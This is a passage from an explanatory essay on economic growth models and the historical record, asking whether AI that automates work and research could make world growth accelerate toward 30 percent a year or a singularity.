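The theory does need the number of researchers to keep growing at a constant rate. Since the share of workers doing research can't rise forever, the population must eventually grow at a constant rate too. With population growth of 1 percent, technology growth falls to 0.32 percent a year, and with a constant population it falls toward zero. Davidson calls steady population growth itself a knife-edge assumption, and doubts that it will hold until 2100 because the United Nations expects population growth to slow.

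Steady population growth is still easier to justify than an e of exactly zero. Twice as many families of the same size have twice as many children, so population grows at a constant rate as long as family size and death rates don't change. Researchers can also measure population growth and check when it departs from the assumption. Davidson thinks it about 75 percent likely that growing population ultimately explains the recent steady growth of income per person. Erdil and Besiroglu also favour the theory, citing studies in which it fits recent data on output, productivity and research better than its rivals. However, they leave some room for explanations based on institutions, such as property rights, in which adding researchers alone would have less effect.

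Economists have tried to find a mechanism that automatically keeps growth steady. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, which Davidson reviews, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep appearing and spread the research more thinly. The incentive to start a firm is just strong enough to hold growth steady, so no parameter needs an exact value. But the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time. Davidson finds both implications implausible, though the model made him think steady long-run growth is slightly more likely.

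### What the models take as given

| Model | What sets long-run growth per person | What economists have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Solow, 1956 | Growth of technology | Technology grows at a constant rate |
| Constant returns to capital, following Romer's 1986 paper | Share of output invested | Returns to capital are exactly constant |
| Romer, 1990 | Number of researchers | e is exactly zero and the number of researchers is constant |
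| Semi-endogenous, from 1995 | Growth in the number of researchers | The number of researchers grows at a constant rate |

Good evidence supports diminishing returns to machines. Without them, poor countries could grow quickly forever just by investing more, and, as Solow pointed out, many more would have done it. It is also hard to dispute that people can share ideas without using them up. The semi-endogenous assumption about researchers fits the second half of the twentieth century, but there is much less reason to expect it to hold through the twenty-first.

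Economists chose many other assumptions, including the Cobb-Douglas equation, a fixed saving rate and constant returns to scale, mainly because they make the models easier to solve. Solow called constant returns a simplification that his model could do without. He also acknowledged that capital and labour settle into balanced growth in his diagram "because of the way I have drawn the productivity curve".

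The remaining assumptions are constant technology growth in Solow's model, purely labour-augmenting progress, and an e of zero. They have little support apart from the record of steady growth itself. Economists kept them because models without them tended to depart from Kaldor's facts. That is a reasonable way to build a model of the twentieth century, but citing both the record and a model fitted to it as evidence that growth will stay steady counts much of the same evidence twice.

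This affects long-range forecasts. Davidson looked at published projections of world output to 2100, including those that climate researchers use, and found that most took technology as given and typically assumed it would grow at a constant rate. The steady growth in income per person that they project therefore comes mostly from that assumption.

The facts that economists want growth models to match have also changed. Jones and Romer wrote in 2010 that there was no longer any interesting debate about how to explain Kaldor's first five facts, and proposed a new list for growth theorists to explain. The second fact on their list is that growth in population and income per person has accelerated over thousands of years, which a model that produces only steady growth can't explain.

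All four models also leave out any way to turn output into more workers. Solow stated this assumption in a footnote to his 1956 paper: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." The assumption had overwhelming evidence behind it in 1956, but it would no longer hold if people could build machines that did everything a worker does.

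## Do models built around steady growth rule out acceleration?

Models built around steady growth don't rule out acceleration, and their equations usually produce it once capital can do all human work. In Solow's 1956 model, growth fades because people keep adding machines to a workforce that investment can't enlarge. If investment could enlarge the workforce too, each extra dollar of capital would add as much output as the one before, and growth would not fade.

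The speed of growth would then depend on how much a dollar of capital produces. Suppose people invest 20 percent of output each year and 5 percent of the capital wears out. With machines doing all the work,

growth of output = 0.20 × (output / capital) − 0.05

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|
| $0.35 | 2% |
| $0.50 | 5% |
| $1.00 | 15% |
| $1.75 | 30% |

American capital now produces about 35 cents of output a year per dollar. If machines no more productive than that automated all work, and technology did not improve, the economy would therefore grow by only 2 percent a year. If output per dollar of capital instead rose by 2 percent a year, growth would pass 30 percent after about 80 years and keep rising.

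Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys what growth models imply about AI, and the possibilities range from a fall in the growth rate to infinite output at a finite date. The result that held up best across models was that completely automating the production of goods would raise growth dramatically and break Kaldor's facts, since labour's share of income would collapse. Automating research alone would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

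### What would an AI worker have to cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated when growth would pass 30 percent even if technology never improved. Their economy uses the standard equation with a weight of 0.7 on labour, and people can invest either in ordinary capital or in AI workers. If s is the share of output invested, growth passes 30 percent when the cost of building one AI worker is below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

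They based the cost on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At the hardware prices they used, matching that would cost about $15,000, so investing 20 percent of output would be enough. Rich Western countries have often invested that much, and East Asian countries have invested more.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations as assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to solve this problem, since at the rate they cite, prices fall tenfold in a little over eight years. Their figure also leaves out robots. If every AI worker needed an industrial welding robot, which they say costs around $100,000, the required investment would rise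 to about 83 percent of output. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the calculation is much more convincing for office work than for physical work such as plumbing.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's condition

Erdil and Besiroglu's other argument lets technology improve. With machines doing all the work, output is

Y = A × K^β

K is now everything that people can build by investing output, including AI workers. The exponent β measures the returns to these accumulable inputs: 1 percent more of them raises output by β percent. Technology, A, follows the semi-endogenous research equation, except that investment in research, I, replaces the number of human researchers:

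growth rate of A = c × I^λ × A^(−φ)

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort helps and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up if

λ/φ + β > 1

If output rises by 1 percent and people invest the same share of it as before, investment in machines and in research also rises by 1 percent.

1. The stock of machines eventually becomes 1 percent larger, which raises output by β percent.
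2. Technology eventually becomes λ/φ percent better, which raises output by the same percentage.
3. Output has now risen by a further λ/φ + β percent, and people invest part of that too.

If the sum is above one, each round of investment brings a larger percentage gain than the last, so growth accelerates. If it is below one, the gains shrink. With the estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ from the study by Bloom and colleagues, growth accelerates if β > 1 − 0.32, or β > 0.68.

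| Case | β | λ/φ + β | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do all research, but goods still need people | 0.30 | 0.62 | Fades |
| Threshold | 0.68 | 1.00 | Steady |
| Machines do everything, but land and energy are fixed | about 0.91 | 1.23 | Speeds up |
| People can build every input | 1.00 | 1.32 | Speeds up |

In the first case, automating research might not be enough. Machines could produce ideas as fast as people could pay for them, but the fixed number of workers making goods would limit how much output there was to invest. In the third case, the 8 or 9 percent of American income that goes to land and energy measures how much they would hold production back.

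The usual argument for a β of 1 is that copying every factory, machine and worker would double output. Land and energy weaken this argument. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that cities cover only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land, and that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. If output could expand a hundredfold before land ran short, it could grow at 30 percent a year for about 18 years.

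The figure of 0.32 is uncertain, so the threshold is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. In Charles Jones's 2002 paper, 1 percent more researchers eventually raised output per hour by 0.27 percent, including the effect of the extra capital firms install when technology improves. Without that capital, the gain is about 0.19 percent, which puts the threshold at 0.81. An economy limited only by land and energy would still meet that threshold. At the bottom of the range Jones considered plausible, the threshold is about 0.97, and the same economy would not meet it.

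The condition determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. An economy just above the threshold could take centuries to reach 30 percent.

### Steady growth and a singularity from one framework

Economists had worked out most of this before the recent boom in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people. Aghion later won the Nobel Prize for his work on innovation and growth.

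In their framework, every task is essential, as in the weak-links formula. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is s. In the long run, output per person then grows at a rate of

g = θ / (1 − s)

If s is 0.3 and machines take over 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth is 2 percent a year. After 50 years, about half of those tasks still need people, and each has twice as many workers available. Output from these weak links therefore rises even if nobody gets better at the work. An economy can keep automating forever in this way without growing faster, much as the American economy seems to have done.

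The same framework produces a singularity if eventually no tasks are left for humans, rather than the number of human tasks shrinking by a constant fraction each period. If machines make all goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. If machines also do the research and the feedback is strong enough, output becomes infinite in finite time.

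World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an even simpler version that Aghion and his co-authors built to examine the idea of an intelligence explosion. This version takes the equation for technology that builds on itself and applies it to a machine's ability, so a single exponent again determines whether growth fades or ends in a singularity.

Aghion and colleagues did not predict a singularity. They stressed that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and a few such tasks would keep growth bounded. In their framework, the outcome depends on whether any such tasks will remain, which can't be determined from a growth model.

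### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

A singularity should leave signs in economic data before it arrives. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for them. He considered two ways computers could cause a singularity. On the demand side, people could spend a growing share of their income on the products improving fastest, until those products dominate the economy. On the supply side, firms could replace workers with ever more productive capital, which requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be above one.

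| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on products with fast-falling prices | Its share of total spending rises | Failed |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Failed |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Failed |
| Capital relative to output | Capital grows much faster than output | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100 percent | Passed |
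| Information technology's share of capital | Rises toward 100 percent | Passed |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the trends that passed his tests were so slow that a singularity would still be many decades away if they continued. Capital's rising share of income is also weak evidence of automation, because market power or house prices can raise it.

The tests are better at detecting a singularity that has begun than at predicting one. Suppose machines take over another 1 percent of today's tasks every year for 100 years and do them at almost no cost, while people and other resources move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 2 percent in the first year and only about 4 percent in the 51st. Growth first exceeds 30 percent in the 93rd year. For most of the century, an economist running Nordhaus's test of productivity would find little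 acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, most of the gains come from automating the last ones.

The supply-side model also leaves out a possible cause of acceleration. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) points out that Nordhaus assumed capital's productivity grows at a constant rate set outside the model. In the paper's own model, firms collect data as they produce, and the data let machines take over more tasks. Each extra piece of data helps less than the one before, but data don't wear out. The accumulating data and investment in capital are together enough to make the model's output infinite at a finite date.

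A more recent test covers only AI research, where faster progress should show up first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-unit increase in the capabilities of AI models raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. The measured gain is below that but has been rising, so the study does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It also warns that past progress in algorithms relied on growing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital could limit that growth. Even if the gain reached 15 percent, it would show acceleration only in AI research, and the rest of the economy could lag far behind.

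### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

Jones and Tonetti went further than earlier theorists by estimating a model of automation from American data and then using it to simulate future growth. In the March 2026 version, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have.

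To measure that gain for private business between 1950 and 2023, they combined official statistics with ChatGPT's history of automation.

1. ChatGPT listed essential tasks and estimated how far each had been automated in each decade. The automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.
2. As people concentrated on fewer tasks, output per worker rose. With an elasticity of 0.3, the model puts this effect at 1.7 / 0.7, or about 2.4 points a year.
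3. The official data imply that technology made labour 2.3 percent more productive each year. Subtracting 2.4 leaves about −0.1, so people's improvement at individual tasks and all other sources of TFP growth together contributed roughly nothing.
4. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so nearly all of it must have come from machines improving faster than people. Machines received 35 percent of income on average, which means their productivity had to grow about 3.6 points a year faster than people's.

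The third step depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as advanced arithmetic, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

They use the same figures to estimate that TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower if automation had stopped in 1950, a loss of 1.0 point a year out of 1.2. As machines kept improving, the tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. The rapid improvement in machines would then have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy.

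The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57 percent. With 0.5, it is 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the smallest gap between machines and people consistent with the data drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving little evidence that automation drove growth.

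Jones and Tonetti have already revised their numbers a lot. In a February 2026 talk, which Balsinde summarised in *Past Automation and Future AI*, they attributed around half of growth to automation and put the gap between machines and people at 5 points.

### One model, two futures

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. People invest part of output in research, new ideas improve machines much more than they improve workers, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated.

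The first of the model's two runs assumes that AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector since 1950. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Business sector | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement relative to people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
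| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the business-sector run, Americans in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would be if growth stayed at its current rate. In the computer run, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks will always need people. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth in both runs eventually falls back toward 0.5 percent a year, because that is how fast people improve at the remaining work.

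The two runs use the same equations, elasticity and difficulty of research, so the large difference between their results comes from the industry that Jones and Tonetti chose to represent the future. The slow acceleration in their model therefore depends on the assumption that AI will resemble the average machine of the past 70 years.

The last row of the table explains why the choice matters so much. When total output rises by 1 percent, the feedback from investment and research eventually raises income per person by that many percent. In the model's baseline case, where the share of human tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is

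g = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Φ is the strength of feedback and n is population growth, set here at 1 percent. With a Φ of 0.95, growth reaches 19 percent a year, but only after far more than a century. If Φ is above one, growth explodes.

The supposedly ordinary future is therefore very close to the boundary. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, Φ passes one if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The rate they measured was 1.7 percent. They used a history of automation compiled by ChatGPT, and such a history is not accurate enough to distinguish the two rates. But when Φ is close to one, growth changes so slowly that the next 75 years look almost the same on either side of the boundary.

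The problem with the computer run is that it starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run American rate, so it describes an economy that has already left its historical path. Jones and Tonetti treat the two runs as extremes and expect an outcome between them. In slides from May 2026, Jones renamed the computer run "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raised its growth rate in 2040 to 13 percent, but barely changed the slower run.

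### What critics say about the simulations

Coey accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it can describe AI. One of his objections is that every new idea in the model raises machines' productivity on all tasks by the same proportion, whereas in practice firms would pay most for ideas that removed the worst bottlenecks. That is fair, but firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the historical automation rate already includes its effects. The objection needs a reason why AI would make it easier to aim research at bottlenecks.

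Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas. A discovery that improves AI counts the same as one that improves tractors, so AI research can't speed up first and then speed up other fields. The model also keeps the difficulty of research fixed at its historical level, although AI might help scientists combine earlier findings or choose better experiments. These objections are stronger because both effects would increase feedback above its past level, though neither has been measured for the economy as a whole.

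Coey would also add digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. In the existing model, a machine already fully replaces a person in any task it takes over, so digital workers would change the results only if they could do tasks that other machines can't. He admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, objects to the data more than the equations. Several of the series that Jones and Tonetti used end in 2017, and none extends beyond 2023, so they contain almost nothing about modern AI. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as examples of work that will need people for several decades. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these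 tasks that growth depends on. After that, he expects shortages of energy and other resources, rather than of human labour, to limit growth.

McCluskey believes that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce his forecast of at least 30 percent growth if it used his assumptions, though he did not run it. His evidence about robots is thin. He relies partly on the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and claims that the trend also applies to physical work. METR's measurements come from tasks done on a computer, and an AI system's ability to write software for eight hours doesn't show that a machine can find a fault behind a plaster wall.

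According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), another model, by Davidson and colleagues, can produce a singularity even when weak links create bottlenecks, as long as automation advances quickly enough.

### Does training in growth models bias economists?

Some takeoff modelers think economists' training makes them worse at thinking about AI. Carl Shulman, who writes on advanced AI, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that economists apply habits from models of steady growth to a situation those models were not built for. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a broader criticism in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025). One of his complaints is that textbooks teach students to sort inputs into labour and capital. An AI that could do any job would be both, since firms could manufacture it like a machine and it could learn new work like a person. Someone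 who classes it only as capital will expect it to make human workers more valuable, as better tools usually have.

There is some evidence for the charge. In a footnote, Solow stated his assumption that capital can't produce labour, and many later models made the same assumption without stating it. Most of the long-range forecasts Davidson examined simply assumed steady technological progress. The World Commerce Review article also says economists have been slow to take an intelligence explosion seriously.

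Economists built many of the models that takeoff modelers now cite. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson published a growth model in which machine intelligence raises annual growth from 4.3 percent to around 40 percent. Nordhaus and Aghion, who are among the most respected economists, both worked out the conditions for a singularity. Charles Jones, whose chart of steady growth is the best-known evidence against explosive growth, calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" in his 2026 essay, *AI and Our Economic Future*. Ben Jones co-wrote a model with a singularity and still found 30 percent growth implausible, so ignorance of such models can't explain his doubts.

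If training does bias these economists, it probably affects the numbers they put into their models. Changing those numbers can change the result a lot. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, while Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Treating the whole business sector as the normal case and computers as the exception is a similar choice. Takeoff modelers may be biased by their experience too, and neither group's background shows whether its numbers are right. People who have spent their careers watching AI improve may underestimate how long it takes to rebuild a factory or get a medicine approved.

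Economists who reviewed Davidson's report raised a more serious objection, which is that a model that fits the past few decades deserves little trust when someone changes its inputs far beyond anything in the data. The estimate of 0.32 for returns to research comes from a period starting in the 1930s, when US research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year. In an economy run by machines, research effort might double every year, and nobody knows whether the same estimate would apply. Nor does anyone know whether β would rise from 0.3 to nearly 1 when machines replaced the last workers, since there could be hidden bottlenecks anywhere between those values.

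Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one reason they avoid high confidence. They still argue that if AI can do most or all tasks in the economy, a probability of explosive growth below 20 percent would be unreasonably low. Someone who doubts that such AI will arrive this century can therefore accept their argument and still consider explosive growth unlikely.

The objection also weakens forecasts of steady growth. An economy in which machines do all the work is equally far from the data whether the forecast is 2 percent growth or 30. The reviewers' argument supports a wide range of possible growth rates. Acemoglu limited his own forecast to ten years and, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes, expressed doubt about any longer forecast of AI's effect on research. The historical data are a reasonable guide over ten years, with people still doing most of the work, but a much weaker guide to an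 economy in which people no longer do.

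## Does the longer historical record show growth speeding up?

World output grows far faster today than it did a few thousand years ago, but economists disagree about how growth sped up. It may have accelerated gradually over 10,000 years, with each expansion of the economy making the next one quicker, or it may have stayed slow until a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. Takeoff modelers usually favour the first account, which makes acceleration the normal pattern and the steady growth since 1870 the exception.

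### World output since 10,000 BC

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) presents a series that writers on both sides have used. The growth rates below come from the version without De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods.

| Period | Yearly growth of world output | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.007% | 10,700 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.07% | 970 |
| 1–1000 | 0.06% | 1,070 |
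| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 680 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.27% | 260 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.56% | 120 |
| 1800–1900 | 1.2% | 60 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 36 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 15 |
| 1970–2000 | 3.4% | 21 |

Growth passed 0.03 percent a year some time after 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1700 and 3 percent around 1950. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years, and the second took about 250. But the rise was uneven. Growth was no faster in the first thousand years AD than in the five thousand years before, and it has been slower since 1970 than in the two decades before that.

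Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so De Long estimated it by multiplying population by income per person. Most of his population figures before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the period after about 200 BC, and on archaeology and anthropology for earlier periods. For income, De Long used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which start in 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that this relationship also held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth.

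The early output figures therefore mostly reflect population. Between 10,000 BC and 1800, world output in this series rose about 470-fold. Population rose 225-fold, while income per person only doubled.

De Long preferred a version that also multiplies the gains since 1800 by about four, because he estimated that three-quarters of modern spending goes to things that did not exist then. He called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. It raises estimated nineteenth-century growth from 1.2 to 1.9 percent a year, so the acceleration looks sharper.

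### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a mechanism that would make growth speed up for as long as people stayed poor.

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Everyone can use an idea once it exists, so technology improves twice as fast.
2. Better technology lets the same land support more people.
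3. Whenever incomes rise above subsistence, population grows until they fall back again. Extra output therefore becomes extra people instead of higher incomes.
4. The larger population produces ideas faster still.

If land has a weight of one-third in production, income per person is proportional to A / p^(1/3), where A is technology and p is population. For income to stay at subsistence, 1 percent better technology must bring 3 percent more people. Technology grows at a rate of c × p, where c measures how inventive each person is, so

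growth rate of population = 3 × c × p

The growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, so if nothing interrupted the process, population would become infinite at a finite date.

The theory applies to the world as a whole, or to any region that shares no ideas with others. It doesn't imply that populous countries are richer, because a small country can use inventions from everywhere.

Kremer tested the theory on world population from one million BC to 1990. He found that population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. The last column of the table applies that estimate to particular dates.

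| Date | Population | Actual yearly growth in the following years | Growth implied by 0.52 points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The simple rule gets the growth rate right to within a factor of two at all of these dates in the last 2,000 years, but for 5000 BC it is wrong by a factor of more than ten. That miss barely affects Kremer's statistics, because they measure errors in percentage points and this one is only 0.03 points. His results held up when he left out everything before 200 BC, but the good overall fit is weak evidence that the rule works for the earliest periods.

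### Five regions that lost contact

Kremer's other test compares several regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC, as ice melted. It doesn't depend on population estimates for ancient times. If the regions started with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
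|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island, near Tasmania | less than 0.01 | 0 |

Kremer judged that by 1500, technology in these regions ranked in the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the four regions still inhabited would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

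This is good evidence that larger populations invent more, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The geographer Jared Diamond has argued that Europe and Asia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Kremer's simplest calculation predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The comparison also can't show whether growth within each region rose smoothly or in jumps, because it covers only the end of the period.

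### Why growth might have stopped speeding up

The third step in Kremer's mechanism eventually fails. People can only have children so fast, so once ideas arrive quickly enough, population can't keep up and incomes rise. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century. In the demographic transition that followed, richer parents began to have fewer children, partly because childcare meant giving up higher wages. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

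Davidson argues that this explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. When extra output led to more people, it also led to more ideas. After the transition, people spent the extra output on better lives instead of larger families. The number of researchers could still grow, but no longer faster and faster just because the economy did. Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that semi-endogenous models therefore give no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880.

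The timing is roughly right. The world's population growth rate kept rising until the 1960s, long after American economic growth had become steady, but most research took place in rich countries, where birth rates had started falling in the nineteenth century.

Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for AI, growth speeds up when λ/φ + β is above one. The transition changed which inputs β covers. Before it, these included people as well as tools and buildings, and only land was fixed.

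| Economy | β | Sum, with λ/φ at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transition, land's weight one-third | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Before the transition, land's weight one-tenth | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| After the transition | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The theory explains the steady growth better than the acceleration. After the transition, the sum is well below one, so growth should settle at a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Before the transition, the result depends on the weight of land. Kremer considered one-third a generous figure for that weight and also tried one-tenth, but nobody measured it in ancient economies. The value of 0.32 comes from modern research, and farmers improving their seeds may have had quite different returns.

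Kremer did find values that reproduce both periods. His λ/φ is 2, about six times the modern estimate, because he assumed that research effort grew only as fast as population. The number of researchers actually grew several times faster than population after 1950, so part of the growth he attributed to population probably came from a larger share of people working in research.

### A projection of infinite output in 2047

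In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably meant the projection as a joke. The world population growth rate then peaked in 1968. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied the same idea to world output, using better statistical methods.

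His data start in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + random shocks

Y is output and s is a constant. Growth speeds up if B is above zero, as with the exponent e in the equation for technology. Roodman put B at about 0.55 in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an online post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. At that value, a tenfold rise in output makes growth about 3.5 times as fast.

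The shocks represent events such as plagues and the fall of empires. Their effects last because a poorer economy grows more slowly. Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one, output took off by 3000 BC, and in others it hadn't by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the model describes the broad path well.

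Starting from actual output in 2019, the median simulation reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. According to Davidson, the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

The model fits the last two centuries less well. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations based on earlier data, and it was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicts. Without the shocks, output becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is current growth. With B at 0.55, output would have had to grow by about 6.5 percent in 2019 to become infinite in 2047. It actually grew by about 3 percent, which gives a date near 2080.

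Roodman took the impossible prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working at some point, since new ideas take time to spread and the economy needs natural resources. When he added exhaustible resources to a simpler model without shocks, output shot upward and then collapsed. He concluded that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, with a wide range of possible futures. He thought another economic explosion would follow if the old patterns continued, most plausibly because of AI, but he didn't know whether they would continue.

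A later version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), still gives a median date of 2047. It contrasts this with a forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population growth slows and catch-up growth ends.

### Hanson's separate eras

The surprises in the nineteenth century suggest that growth may have risen in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In this model, a new way of producing things starts small, grows faster than the old economy, and eventually makes up most of the economy. The table comes from a 2000 revision of the paper, which adds four such economies together.

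| Era | When it became the largest | Output doubles every | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 6,400 years |
| Unnamed | 1730 | 58 years | 170 years |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | Still continuing |

Hanson found the unnamed era hard to interpret and suspected that it merely smoothed the change from farming to industry. He preferred a version with three eras and a slower transition. In that version, industrial output grows by about 11.6 percent a year, doubling every 6.3 years, but industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. If that were right, world growth should have been rising toward 11.6 percent, but it has fallen since the 1960s.

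Hanson's four-era model missed the output data by 1.8 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best smooth accelerating curve. But the model adds up four economies and so has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple accelerating curve has at most three. Part of its better fit comes from those extra numbers. As a check, Hanson refitted both of his models using only data up to 1900. The four-era model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the next century, and the version he preferred predicted 22-fold. In his data, output grew 37-fold.

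Even if the historical record consists of separate growth eras, growth won't necessarily stay near its current rate. If the next era sped up growth as much as farming and industry did, output would double about every two weeks. Hanson thought such a change was likely within a century if future transitions resemble past ones, but two or three transitions are thin evidence for that forecast.

### Can the data tell a trend from a jump?

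Garfinkel (2020) accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Changing one of these figures can remove the early acceleration. De Long mentions an estimate of 40 million people around 5000 BC, eight times the usual 5 million. With the higher estimate, the population growth rate would have fallen after 5000 BC instead of rising tenfold.

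The estimate for AD 1 matters just as much. Debating Garfinkel in the post's comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested checking for a speed-up by running the growth rate after AD 1 backwards. On the usual figures, population rose from 170 million in AD 1 to 425 million in 1500. At that rate, only about 380,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BC, compared with the usual estimate of 4 million, so growth must have been slower before AD 1. But the demographer John Durand put population at roughly 300 million in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500. Running that rate backwards gives about 9 million people in 10,000 BC, and some researchers have suggested 10 million. On those figures, growth didn't speed up between 10,000 BC and 1500.

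Garfinkel's estimates of the equivalent of B from population data up to 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both constant growth and fairly strong acceleration. He also looked at archaeological evidence, such as radiocarbon dates, and thought the best data sets fitted a single jump slightly better than smooth acceleration.

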